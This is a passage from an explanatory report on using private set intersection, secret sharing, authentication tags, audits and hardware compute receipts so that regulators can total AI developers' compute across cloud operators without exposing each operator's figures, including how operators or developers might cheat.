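Private set intersection prevents this by adding a secret that each operator keeps to itself. A common version uses the same mathematics as the Diffie–Hellman key exchange that operators can use to agree on masks. Here is a toy version modulo 107, following the steps in OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman*:

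1. Both operators turn names into numbers with the same public hash function. Heron becomes 11, Kestrel 75, Osprey 3 and Wren 90.
2. A raises the numbers for its three customers to its secret power, 5, and sends B the results: 16, 19 and 29.
3. B raises these to its own secret power, 7, and returns 62, 52 and 30 in the same order. It also raises its own customers' numbers to the power 7 and sends A the results, which are 10, 89 and 14.
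4. A raises B's three numbers to the power 5 and gets 62, 52 and 42.

The numbers 62 and 52 are on both lists, so A knows that Heron and Kestrel are also B's customers. The numbers match because the order in which the powers are applied makes no difference. A can't identify Wren by hashing likely names, because it would have to raise each hash to B's secret power to test a guess.

If B shuffles the three numbers before returning them, A learns only that there are two common customers. Each operator also learns the length of the other's list, unless they pad their lists with made-up entries.

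An operator that runs the protocol more than once can identify a shared customer from the number of matches alone. For example, A could remove Heron from its list, run the protocol again, see the count fall from two to one, and conclude that Heron buys from B. *Asymmetric Private Set Intersection with Applications to Contact Tracing* (Angelou, Benaissa and colleagues, 2020) recommends limiting repeated queries and changing the secret key. The paper's software matched 1,000 entries against a million in about 0.4 seconds, after three minutes of preparation.

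### Google's private intersection-sum

A list of common customers doesn't show how much compute they used. Private intersection-sum also adds up figures attached to the matches, and companies have used it at scale in advertising. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google deployed it to measure whether advertisements lead to sales. An advertising company knows who saw an advertisement, and a shop knows who bought something and how much they spent. They want to know how many people did both, and what those people spent in total, without exchanging their lists.

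Suppose A takes the part of the advertising company and supplies only names, while B takes the part of the shop and also supplies figures:

1. A sends its blinded names, 16, 19 and 29, in random order.
2. B raises them to its secret power and returns 62, 52 and 30, again in random order, so A can't tell which number belongs to which customer.
3. B sends its own blinded names, each with its encrypted usage figure: 10 with an encrypted 31, 89 with an encrypted 60, and 14 with an encrypted 9. Google used Paillier's scheme for this, and only B has the key.
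4. A raises B's blinded names to its own secret power and finds that 62 and 52 match. It adds the two encrypted figures attached to them, refreshes the randomness in the result and sends it to B.
5. B decrypts the result and gets 91.

With only three customers, B can work out that 91 must be 31 plus 60, and so identify both matches. Google's lists were long enough to make this much harder, with about 100,000 entries on each side in a typical run. Each pair of companies did around 1,000 runs a day. Ion and colleagues also describe a version in which A stops before adding anything if there are too few matches.

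One run took 74.4 seconds of computing on a single processor core, counting both companies' work, and the companies exchanged 8.1 megabytes. At cloud prices, that cost 0.084 US cents, or 84 cents for a full day's runs. Three quarters of the cost was for moving data. Nobody needed the results immediately, so each company's program checked a shared folder every few minutes for the other's next message. At the same rate, two lists of 120 customers would need about a tenth of a second of computing.

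Google chose this protocol partly for its simplicity, which Ion and colleagues say makes it easier to explain to the businesses involved, and to test, audit and maintain. The protocol was also about 20 times cheaper to run than newer general-purpose methods based on garbled circuits. It assumes that both sides are semi-honest, but *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality* (Miao and Patel, 2020) presents a version that is secure against malicious parties.

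The 91 is of little use to a regulator, though, because it combines two developers' compute and leaves out everything they bought from A. The regulator needs each developer's total across both operators, which is 69 for Heron and 65 for Kestrel.

### Totals per customer across many operators

With all four operators taking part, a protocol should group the records by customer, add up each group and reveal only the customers above the threshold, in this case just Heron.

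Cryptographers have extended private set intersection to many parties. *Multiparty Private Set Intersection Cardinality and Its Applications* (2024) presents a protocol that counts the items all parties have in common. It took 71 seconds for 16 parties with about a million items each. But a developer that splits its compute rarely uses every operator, so this count would usually miss it. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find items that at least a chosen number of parties hold, which also reveals who holds them.

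Yang and colleagues' method builds on Shamir's secret sharing. A lead operator splits each customer's name into shares. Each other operator receives a correct share if it has the same customer, or a random number that looks like a share if it doesn't. The leader later collects the shares and can rebuild a name only if enough operators had correct ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an earlier protocol took more than nine hours for ten parties with only 32 items each. For five parties with 16,384 items each, their two protocols were 505 and 15,056 times as fast as the earlier one. The slower of the two gives stronger protection against collusion.

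However, this counts operators and ignores how much compute each one supplied. With a minimum of three operators, the protocol would reveal both Heron and Kestrel, although Kestrel is below the compute threshold, and it would miss a developer that bought 54 units from each of two operators. The leader also finds only names on its own list, so the operators would have to take turns leading.

Private heavy-hitter protocols find the most common entries in many people's data. In Poplar, built by Boneh and colleagues, two servers search for popular entries one binary digit at a time. They count how many entries begin with 0 and how many with 1, drop any group that is too small, and split the rest by the next digit. In a test with 400,000 users, two servers on opposite sides of the US found the 200 most popular entries in 54 minutes. Poplar counts people, so operator A would have to send 38 separate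 reports of "Heron" to enter its figure.

*Mastic* (Mouris, Patton and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a regulator needs, because its protocol attaches an amount to each entry and finds the entries with the largest totals. A draft specification, IETF's *Mastic* (2025), gives the example of a browser company looking for web pages that load slowly. For compute, the entry would be the customer and the amount its usage. According to an IACR announcement, Mastic is the first protocol to solve this problem and is more than ten times as fast as Poplar at finding common entries. The draft has since expired, according to IETF's *The Mastic VDAF*.

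The main difficulty is that these searches use totals for groups of entries, and operators have few large customers to hide in a group. Suppose Osprey and Wren buy nothing from C or D, and the four customers' codes begin with 00 for Heron, 01 for Osprey, 10 for Kestrel and 11 for Wren. If the servers see each total as they search, they learn this:

| Code begins with | Total | What the servers do |
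|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | Continue |
| 1 | 94 | Stop |
| 00 | 108 | Continue |
| 01 | 12 | Stop |

They have learned Osprey's exact total, even though Osprey is far below the threshold. In a crowd of 400,000 users, a group total reveals much less about any one person. The servers could avoid the leak by running a secure comparison on each group's total without opening it, but this would take more work.

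### Grouping with blinded names or secret shares

Operators could also build the function they need by combining blinded names with encrypted figures. Several organisations would first create a key in parts. The rest would work like this:

1. For each customer, an operator prepares a row with the blinded name, the encrypted usage figure and an encrypted copy of the name.
2. Each operator's list passes through all the others. Each of them raises the blinded names to its own secret power, refreshes the encryption and shuffles the rows.
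3. The regulator's server collects the four lists, puts rows with the same blinded name together and adds their encrypted figures. It now has encryptions of 108, 85, 12 and 9.
4. The key holders run a secure comparison on each total. Only the 108 is above the threshold, so they decrypt only Heron's name.

The regulator can't test guesses at the blinded names unless all four operators help it. But it can see that one customer appears on all four lists, one on the lists of A, B and D, and two on only one list. Since some developers announce their contracts, this pattern might be enough to identify them.

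Secret sharing can hide the pattern too. Operators send shares of every name and figure to three servers, which test each pair of rows from different operators for a matching name. The result of each test, e_ij, is a hidden 1 if rows i and j match and a hidden 0 if they don't. The servers then give each row its customer's total,

T_i = x_i + Σ_j e_ij · x_j

where x_i is the figure in row i and the sum runs over the other operators' rows. For A's row about Heron, this is 38 + 31 + 24 + 15 = 108. The servers compare every total with the threshold and open only the names above it, after shuffling the rows so that nobody can tell which operators they came from.

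With 120 customers at each of four operators, there are 86,400 pairs to test. Wang and colleagues' timings for 64-digit comparisons over a long-distance network suggest that testing them would take about two minutes, not counting the preparation. The number of pairs grows quickly as the lists get longer, but a regulator interested only in large customers wouldn't need long ones. This version takes more computing than blinding but reveals less, and the Estonian tax study showed that three servers can match far larger sets of records.

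Either version needs a way to carry totals forward from month to month. If operators used the same secret powers every month, the regulator's server could follow each blinded customer over time. Using new powers each month would prevent that, but last month's totals could not then be matched with this month's. The simplest solution is for each operator to keep a running total for each customer and enter it every month.

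### Subsidiaries, resellers and shell companies

None of these protocols can match a customer that appears under different names. "Heron AI Inc." and "Heron AI, Inc." have different hashes, so operators would need to agree on an identifier for each customer. Ion and colleagues assumed that both sides already had one and called finding it a separate problem.

People often have an identifying number that can be used to match their records. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Input privacy for vertical federated learning* (2024) describes a pilot in which researchers led by Georgetown University matched US student-aid records without revealing anyone's social security number. For companies, the nearest equivalent is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used mainly in finance. It solves the problem of inconsistent spelling, but each subsidiary that registers gets its own code.

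Suppose Heron spreads its compute like this:

| Operator | Name on the contract | Compute | Total if operators can link every row so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heron AI Inc. | 38 | 38 |
| B | Heron Europe Ltd, a subsidiary | 31 | 69 |
| C | A reseller that passes all the compute on to Heron | 24 | 93 |
| D | A shell company that Heron secretly controls | 15 | 108 |

One missing link can change the answer from "yes" to "no". The register of Legal Entity Identifiers also records many companies' parents, so operators could use the code of the group's top parent. That would link the first two rows if both companies had registered and declared their parent correctly.

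A reseller creates a different problem, because it is a real company with its own customers. C would have to require the reseller to say who uses the chips, and the law would have to specify whether C or the reseller reports Heron's 24 units. If both reported them, Heron's total would rise to 132. If C reported only the reseller's name, a reseller with a hundred small customers could look like a large developer.

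Registers of beneficial owners might link the shell company to Heron, but they depend largely on what companies declare. Owners can also fall below the one-quarter threshold, as when five people each own a fifth of a company, although a rule about control may still cover them. Know-your-customer duties would help by requiring D to check who was behind the contract. In 2023, Egan and Heim noted that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

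Operators could also match payment accounts or directors, which a developer may forget to vary. But each extra identifier makes false matches more likely, since unrelated companies may share a payment agent or a professional director. The regulator should treat such a match as a reason to check the companies' ownership before adding their compute together.

Identifiers are therefore good enough to add up compute for developers that openly use several operators. They are much less effective against a developer that deliberately splits its work across operators, which is the kind a regulator would most want to find.

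### Linking jobs with compute receipts

A regulator needs evidence that stays with a model as it moves between operators, because even a perfect list of customers wouldn't show which jobs belong to the same model.

Operators could collect a simple version of this evidence today by hashing the large files that customers bring in and take out. If a file leaves A and the same file arrives at B, the hashes match. Nobody could guess the contents of a half-trained model, so hashing protects these files much better than it protects names. But Heron could prevent a match by changing a single number in the file.

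*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stronger version for future chips. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does and issues signed receipts recording how much compute went into a result. Other processors could combine the receipts, for instance by adding up the compute from three devices and certifying only that the total was below some limit. This is very similar to the sum and comparison in a multiparty protocol, but it relies on trusted hardware instead of servers that don't collude.

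Adding up receipts carelessly would count some compute twice. Suppose A does the first 38 units of training, and B and C each continue from a copy of the result, adding 31 and 24 units. D then merges their models and trains the merged model for another 15 units. B's version has taken 69 units and C's has taken 62. Adding these to D's 15 gives 146, but that counts A's 38 units twice, so the true total is 108.

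*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same project, proposes avoiding this by recording each source separately. When a chip starts up, it gets a new random session number and a counter set to zero. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it also sends its full log of sources and their operation counts. The receiving chip adds any new sources to its own log and keeps the higher count for those already listed. A log with a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data AI chips normally exchange.

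These logs would leave out abandoned experiments, as EU guidance allows, because their compute doesn't contribute to the final model. But they may also miss the compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer discards, which the EU counts.

A developer could also hide compute by passing off earlier results as ordinary outside data. Heron might remove the receipt from text that D's chips had generated, then tell C that people had written the text. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that an auditor could inspect samples of outside data and certify the data's hash. Alternatively, the chips could accept large files only after a delay. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and the next could start only after three months, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months, but a developer that wanted only 1.08 × 10^26 would need one restart.

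Receipts can also help find work that nobody has declared. Petrie and colleagues describe compute accounting, which compares the declared uses of a group of chips with the total computation those chips could have done. If an operator's receipts cover only 80 percent of its chips' capacity, a regulator can ask about the other 20 percent.

None of this helps with the millions of chips already in use unless operators can add the new hardware to them. In 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimated that deployment could take two to four years if integration was straightforward, and longer if chip designers had to build the system into new products. Petrie and colleagues also expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, because their enclosures might not resist every attack.

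## Parties that pool what they see or break the protocol

Every protocol for adding, comparing or matching the operators' figures depends on organisations that might cheat. Some could pool what they hold to work out operator A's figure of 38, and others could send wrong numbers to change the answer.

With additive shares, all three servers would have to pool their information to learn A's figure. Any two could do it with Shamir's scheme and a quorum of two. With pairwise masks, the regulator would need help from B, C and D, who each know one of A's masks (417, 236 and 880). Subtracting these from A's message of 571 gives 38 modulo 1,000. But those four parties could also get 38 by subtracting the other operators' figures of 31, 24 and 15 from the total, so the masks add no weakness.

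### How many cheats a protocol can withstand

Besides keeping the inputs hidden, a protocol may guarantee that nobody can make the honest parties accept a wrong answer. It may also guarantee delivery, meaning that cheating parties cannot stop the honest parties from getting the answer. Fairness is a weaker guarantee than delivery, and means that cheating parties get the answer only if the honest parties get it too.

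A larger quorum protects secrecy better but makes the result easier to block. With n servers and a quorum of k, up to k − 1 servers can pool their shares and learn nothing, and up to n − k can stop responding without blocking the result. To withstand t servers that may do either, the protocol needs t to be at most k − 1 and at most n − k. Adding these two conditions gives 2t ≤ n − 1, so fewer than half of the servers can be cheats.

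Wrong numbers are harder to deal with than missing ones. In the example of Shamir's scheme, the three servers held 335, 562 and 789, which lie on a line that starts at 108. If server 3 announces 779 instead, the three points no longer lie on a line, which shows that a share is wrong but not which one. Servers 1 and 2 give a total of 108, servers 1 and 3 give 113, and servers 2 and 3 give 128. A fourth server would identify the wrong share, because its own share, 7, fits the line through servers 1 and 2 and neither of the other lines. In general, correcting t wrong shares takes 2t more shares than the quorum. The quorum must be at least t + 1 to keep the figures secret from t cheating servers, so the number of servers, n, must be at least 3t + 1. This means that fewer than a third of the servers can cheat.

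The one-third limit applies when servers can only send each other private messages. A cheating server can then send different messages to servers 1 and 2, and neither can prove what it received. The limit rises to one half if the servers also have a broadcast channel, on which everyone receives the same message. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* shows how to compute any function in this setting, using proofs about the shares. Servers can ignore a share whose proof fails, so a wrong share does no more harm than a missing one.

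| Servers | Cheats withstood with private messages only | Cheats withstood with broadcast as well | Cheats withstood if the protocol may stop without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The guarantees in the last column, like those of encryption, rely on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Even if only one server is honest, the dishonest servers cannot read the inputs or make a wrong answer pass as correct, but they can stop the protocol after seeing the result. Without an honest majority, fairness and guaranteed output delivery "cannot always be obtained" (Cohen and Lindell, 2016, *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*).

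This limit goes back to *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986), which considers two computers that must agree on a random bit. At any point, each computer can work out a fallback bit, which it would output if the other stopped responding. The two fallback bits are unrelated before the first message and identical at the end, so some message must make them more likely to match. A cheater can check its own fallback bit just before sending that message and stop responding if the bit is unfavorable. If the two computers always agree when both are honest, and the protocol takes r rounds, some cheating strategy can shift the odds by at least 1/(8r + 2). With eight rounds, a cheater could make a fair coin land its way at least 51.5 percent of the time. Adding rounds lowers this minimum bias but never brings it to zero. The proof extends to larger groups by treating each half of the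 group as one computer.

Additive sharing among three servers has the same weakness even with only one cheating server, because it needs every server's subtotal. If servers 1 and 2 announce their subtotals of 940 and 412 first, server 3 can add its own 756, get the total, 108, and shut down, leaving the other two with a meaningless number.

### Tags that expose a changed subtotal

At least everyone can see when a server stops. With plain additive shares, nobody can see that a server has lied. Suppose server 3 announces 746 instead of 756. The sum is then

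940 + 412 + 746 = 2,098

which is 98 modulo 1,000, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Any total from 0 to 999 is possible, so nothing about the 98 looks wrong. Server 3 doesn't need to know the true total, since taking off anything from 8 to 108 would have worked. The developer, which knows its own total, could also tell a friendly host how much to take off.

Servers can expose such changes by attaching a tag, called a message authentication code, to every hidden number. The best-known system of this kind is SPDZ. Damgård, Pastro and colleagues designed it in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* to withstand cheating by all but one of the parties. Each tag is the hidden number multiplied by a secret key. The servers hold the tag and the key only as shares, so no single server knows either one.

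Tags need a prime modulus, so this example uses 1,009 and changes server 3's subtotal to 774:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 1,009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 940 | 412 | 774 | 108 |
| Key | 512 | 90 | 754 | 347 |
| Tag | 620 | 285 | 247 | 143 |

The tag is right, because 347 × 108 is 143 modulo 1,009. In simplified form, the servers check it like this:

1. Each server commits to its shares of the total and the tag.
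2. The servers reveal their shares of the key. Each server also holds a private key for checking that nobody lies in this step.
3. The servers open their commitments, add up the shares and multiply the total by the key.

If server 3 had committed to 764 instead of 774, the total would be 98, and the correct tag for that total would be 709. The tag shares would still add up to 143, so the servers would reject the result. To hide the change, server 3 would have had to add 566 to its tag share, but it needed the key to calculate that number, and the key was still secret when it committed. A blind guess would succeed once in 1,009 tries, or about once in 18 billion billion with a 64-bit modulus.

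Operators never see the key. Before any figures arrive, the servers prepare tagged random numbers, such as a hidden 600, and reveal that number to operator A alone. To submit its figure of 38, A announces 38 − 600, which is 447 modulo 1,009. The servers add 447 to the hidden 600 and adjust its tag to match, which gives them a tagged 38. Tags add up as the figures do, so the servers get the tag for the total without exchanging messages.

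Preparation takes most of the time. Damgård and colleagues measured about 13 milliseconds to prepare each multiplication for three parties, and 0.05 milliseconds to carry it out. A 64-digit comparison takes 120 multiplications, so checking 120 developers monthly would need about 37 minutes of preparation a year, not counting the random digits. Later methods are much faster. *Overdrive* (Keller, Pastro and Rotaru, 2017) describes a 2016 method that was two orders of magnitude faster than an earlier SPDZ implementation. For two parties, the paper's own method was 6 times as fast as the 2016 method on a local network and 20 times as fast over long distances.

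In this design, the servers cannot reuse the key after revealing it, which is inconvenient if they carry totals from month to month. Later versions of SPDZ check tags without revealing the key. But tags only protect numbers after they enter the protocol, so if operator A enters 19 instead of 38, the tag check will still pass and the servers will certify a total of 89.

### Catching cheats some of the time

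In 2007, when full protection against cheating was still very slow, Aumann and Lindell looked for a faster alternative in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They considered companies and officials who would cheat if they could get away with it but could not risk the embarrassment of being caught. Under their definition, called covert security, honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, the deterrence factor. A cheater who escapes detection may learn the others' inputs or change the answer.

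Aumann and Lindell's protocol uses garbled circuits, in which one organisation encrypts the whole calculation and a second works through it. A dishonest first organisation could supply a circuit that always ends in "no". Under covert security, it has to supply two circuits. The second organisation chooses one at random, makes the first reveal how it built that circuit, and uses the other for the real calculation. If one circuit is bad, the second organisation has a 1 in 2 chance of catching it. With ten circuits, the chance is 9 in 10. The two-circuit version takes about twice as much work as a protocol for semi-honest parties. Aumann and Lindell warn that simple versions of this idea don't meet their definition of covert security, and that one earlier protocol was open to real attacks.

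*From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) showed how to convert a semi-honest protocol for groups with an honest majority into one that catches cheating with probability 1/4, again using about twice the resources.

Whether such odds deter anyone depends on the penalty. If a cheat gains G when it succeeds and pays a fine P when it is caught, cheating loses money on average when

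P > G · (1 − ε) / ε

where ε is the deterrence factor. Suppose a wrong "no" is worth $10 million to a server's host. The fine would have to exceed $30 million if the chance of detection is 1/4, $10 million if it is 1/2, and about $1.1 million if it is 9/10.

A regulator has little reason to accept these odds, because the tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that full protection would cause no noticeable delay with so few comparisons.

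### Proving who cheated

The tags in SPDZ show that someone cheated but not who. Damgård and colleagues say the cheater can be identified, but they did not know how to do it without the work growing faster than the number of parties. That growth would matter little with three servers. Without identification, a host that wants to prevent a "yes" can ruin every attempt and blame the others.

*Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010) sets a stricter standard, under which the honest parties must learn the identity of at least one party responsible if cheating stops the protocol. According to the paper, most multiparty protocols already meet this standard.

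A regulator that wants to fine server 3 needs evidence that would convince a court as well as servers 1 and 2. Ordinary covert security doesn't provide it. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) says this drawback rules out many practical uses. It credits Asharov and Orlandi with a 2012 solution that lets the honest party produce a proof of cheating that any third party can check.

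For a plain sum, operators can make the servers' work publicly checkable by publishing a commitment to every share. Some commitments can be multiplied to give a commitment to the sum of the committed numbers, much as Paillier's ciphertexts can. In the original example, server 3 received 625, 97, 46 and 988. Anyone could multiply the four commitments and check the result against the subtotal server 3 announced. A subtotal of 756 would pass. If server 3 announced 746 instead, the check would fail and show that server 3 alone was at fault. Server 3 would also have to check each share against its commitment on arrival and report any mismatch at once. Otherwise, an operator could frame it by sending a share that didn't match.

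These checks reveal nothing about the shares. A secure comparison needs similar proofs for each multiplication, which takes more work, but still not much for about a hundred developers.

### Who could run the servers

No proof can show that two hosts have secretly pooled their shares, because pooling leaves no trace in the protocol. The only protection is to choose hosts that are unlikely to do it.

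Browser makers have faced the same choice. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wanted to know when a website suddenly became slow without collecting sensitive information about individual users (*Built for Privacy*, 2023). Firefox now splits such measurements into two shares and sends them to servers run by different organisations. One belongs to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit that calls the service Divvi Up. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) says that Divvi Up has run for more than three years and processed over 4.5 billion reports, and that the hardest barrier to such systems was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server.

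The protocol behind Divvi Up relies on more honesty than a regulator could assume. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, explains that individual measurements stay private if at least one server is honest, but the result is correct only if both are. Either server can change the result by any amount or refuse to provide it. That may be acceptable for page-loading times, which neither host has much reason to falsify. For compute, the servers would also need tags or published commitments.

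ISRG and Mozilla are separate organisations, but they have ties. USENIX's *Production Multi-Party Computation via the Distributed Aggregation Protocol* mentions that Jones, who works on Divvi Up, previously led Mozilla's cryptography engineering team. Meta has also helped to fund the service, according to ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta*. None of this suggests that the hosts would pool browser data. But Meta trains AI models in its own data centers, so the host of a server that adds up AI compute could hardly accept funding from Meta.

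The main candidates for hosting a compute server all have ties that someone would need to check:

| Host | Reasons to choose it | Ties that could compromise it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator | Has security engineers and wants to protect its own figure | Competes with other operators; may train models or own part of the developer |
| The regulator | Wants the correct answer | Would like to see the separate figures; may have power to demand other hosts' shares |
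| An auditor | Has professional rules and a reputation to lose | May audit or advise several operators and depend on their fees |
| A university | Has done this before, in the Boston pay study | May receive grants or free computing from operators; researchers may leave for AI companies |
| A civil-society body | Has done this before, in browser measurement | May depend on a few donors |

Cloud hosting is a problem here because the cloud companies are the operators whose figures are being added up. Jones and Geoghegan say that Divvi Up runs on ordinary cloud infrastructure, but if a university rented a machine from operator A to run server 2, A would physically control a machine that held shares of its competitors' figures. If all three hosts rented from A, A could collect all the shares. A server on a participating operator's machines is therefore not independent, even if another organization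 runs it. The workload is small enough for each host to run it on a computer in its own building.

If all three hosts install software updates from the same supplier, one malicious update could also send every share to the same place. Ideally, at least one host would run a separately written program. Divvi Up's software is open source and follows a public specification, so others can write compatible versions.

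Finally, if all three hosts are in one country, a single court or agency may be able to order them to hand over the operators' shares. A statute could forbid such orders, and the hosts could delete the shares promptly. Putting a host in another country would also help, though governments can cooperate to obtain the shares.

The regulator could reasonably run one server, an outside body chosen jointly by the operators could run another, and a university or civil-society body that both sides accept could run the third. Recovering a figure should require all three servers. This would let any host block the answer, but that risk is more acceptable than disclosure because the law can punish a host that refuses, and nobody can make a disclosed figure secret again. If a host loses its shares by accident, the operators can send new ones because they still have their figures.

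### When a party refuses to finish

Operators can also refuse to take part. If only the regulator receives the final shares, no server or operator can learn the answer from the protocol and then refuse to finish its part. But the developer can still warn a friendly operator before the protocol begins.

An operator that stops a run only when the answer would be "yes" largely reveals that answer. Suppose the regulator expects one developer in ten to be above the threshold, and technical failures stop 2 percent of runs. If an operator friendly to the developers stops every run that would end in "yes", then 1,000 developers would produce 100 deliberate stops and 18 technical failures among the other 900. A developer whose run stopped would therefore have an 85 percent chance of being above the threshold.

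The operator could weaken this signal by also refusing sometimes when the answer would be "no". If 20 percent of those runs stopped, the chance would fall to 36 percent. Even 85 percent is not proof, and honest operators would come under suspicion whenever their systems failed. A regulator should therefore not treat a refusal as a "yes".

The better remedy is to legally require the operators and the servers' hosts to complete the protocol. This requirement has to apply from the start, since an operator that had been warned could otherwise withhold its shares. An operator whose system failed would get a short deadline to try again, and one that still refused would pay a fine larger than anything the developer could offer it. The law could also require that operator to give the regulator its figure in confidence, so that refusing would reveal more than taking part.

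This last rule must apply only to the operator that refused. If every stopped run forced all four operators to disclose their figures, a regulator that hosted a server could stop the protocol itself to collect the figures. The duty to complete the protocol therefore depends on being able to identify who stopped it, using evidence that both the operators and the regulator can check.

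## Operators that enter false figures

If operator D enters 5 instead of its true 15, Heron's total falls from 108 to 98 and the regulator receives a "no". None of the protocols described so far prevents this, because they accept whatever figure an operator enters, as even the imaginary trusted party would.

Operators can falsify their entries in several ways:

| False entry | Effect |
|---|---|
| D enters 5 for Heron instead of 15 | Heron's total falls from 108 to 98 |
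| D enters 5 for Heron and credits the other 10 to Osprey | Heron's total falls to 98, and Osprey's rises from 12 to 22 |
| C enters 20 for Kestrel, which bought nothing from it | Kestrel's total rises from 85 to 105 |
| D enters 980 for Heron, which is −20 modulo 1,000 | Heron's total falls to 73 |

An operator that leaves work out can lower a total by no more than its own true figure. Heron is 8 units over the threshold, so even D, its smallest supplier, could hide the crossing by leaving out its 15 units. If a fifth operator had supplied another 32 units, Heron would be 40 over, and no operator could hide the crossing alone by omission. A negative entry removes this limit because it cancels compute that other operators reported honestly.

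Crediting Heron's compute to Osprey is harder to notice than leaving it out, because D's sales still add up to the right amount. C might enter a false figure for Kestrel if it had a stake in Heron and wanted the regulator to investigate Kestrel, Heron's rival.

The motive to lie is strongest when the operator and the developer are one company or close partners. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon as examples. They suggest making an operator's licence, or its access to the newest chips, depend on following the rules, and using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. But an operator with no stake in a developer may still want to please a customer that pays it billions of dollars.

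### Proving that a figure is possible

The easiest defence is to reject impossible figures. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system that does this without revealing the figures. Each participant sends each of several servers a secret share of its figure and a share of a proof that the figure passes some public test.

Suppose the test is that D's figure lies between 0 and 63, so it fits in six binary digits. D's 15 is 001111. In simplified form, the proof works like this:

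1. D sends the servers shares of each digit. If a digit d is really 0 or 1, then d × (d − 1) is 0.
2. D draws one curve, f, through the six values of d and another, g, through the six values of d − 1. It starts both curves at random heights, which keeps the digits hidden. D multiplies the curves to get a third, h, and sends the servers shares of it.
3. The servers can work out their own shares of f and g. They pick a random point and check that f × g equals h there. They also check that h is zero at all six digits.

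A false h from D could match f × g at no more than twelve points. D would escape detection at most about 1 percent of the time with a modulus of 1,009, and almost never with a realistic modulus. The servers have to multiply two hidden numbers only once, however many digits there are.

Five servers around the world took 5.7 times as long to add up figures with Prio as with no privacy, and 267 times as long with conventional proofs. For a survey with 434 true-or-false questions, each participant needed 26 milliseconds of computing.

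This test rules out the 980, because it doesn't fit in six digits. It also stops C from inflating Kestrel's total by more than C's own chips could have supplied. But it accepts both 5 and 15, so it can't detect an operator entering one in place of the other. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh write that their system, Prio, can reject a car's report of 100,000 km/h, but not a false report of a legal speed. Like Divvi Up, Prio guarantees a correct result only if every server is honest.

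### Committing now and auditing later

To catch a plausible lie, someone has to check the operator's records. Each quarter, operators could publish commitments to the figures they enter and to the billing records behind them. The regulator would then pick some operators at random and send an auditor to open their commitments and compare the figures with invoices, payments and usage logs. Because the operators have already committed, an operator that lied can't alter its books after learning that the auditor is coming. The auditor sees only the selected operators' figures.

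If each operator has a one-in-five chance of an audit every quarter, a repeated lie survives a year with probability

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

and two years with probability 0.17. A single lie would be almost as exposed if operators entered running totals, because the missing 10 units would make every later total wrong too.

By the time an auditor finds the lie, the developer may have already released its model without meeting its legal duties. The regulator can no longer take back the gain from the lie, so the fine must exceed that gain divided by the chance of catching the lie. For a lie worth $10 million that lasts a year, that chance is 0.59 and the fine must exceed $17 million. If auditors overlook half of the lies in the records they inspect, the chance drops to 0.34 and the fine must exceed $29 million.

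These sums are reliable only if the records are genuine. An operator can alter its billing data far more easily than its customers can, and D could write a false invoice to match its false figure. If D and Heron belong to the same company, there may be no invoice. An auditor would then need evidence from outside the company, such as chip makers' sales records or electricity bills. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of sales and transfers of advanced AI chips, from which the auditor could at least learn how many chips D should have.

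### Comparing the operators' figures with the developer's

The developer knows what it bought from each operator, so it could also submit hidden figures. The servers could then test whether these match the operators' figures without revealing either set. If Heron reported 38, 31, 24 and 15 while D entered 5, the regulator would learn only that the figures for D don't match. This would take one interval test per operator, which is very little computation.

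Testing each operator separately is better than comparing two totals, because errors can cancel out in a total. If A entered 10 too many and D entered 10 too few, the totals would match, but two of the four tests would fail. The developer should also report all the compute it bought, not only what the law counts, because otherwise an honest report could produce a mismatch.

This comparison works well when the developer has no part in the lie. Kestrel would report that it bought nothing from C, which contradicts C's figure of 20, and the regulator could ask both for documents. The comparison also works well if D makes an honest mistake in measuring Heron's usage. But if Heron and D have agreed to hide the crossing, which is when the motive to lie is strongest, Heron will also report 5 and the two figures will match.

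### Meters in the chips

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK all relied on companies' self-reported figures as of April 2026, and none had an independent technical way to check them. Chips could instead report their own work. Today's chips could do this with their performance counters, but these counters were designed for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore considers them the weakest kind of meter against an operator that wants to cheat.

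A stronger meter would sign its count with a secret key inside the chip, and the protocol would accept only signed figures. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototypes of such meters. It cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such security features, and another four years to get them into enough data centers.

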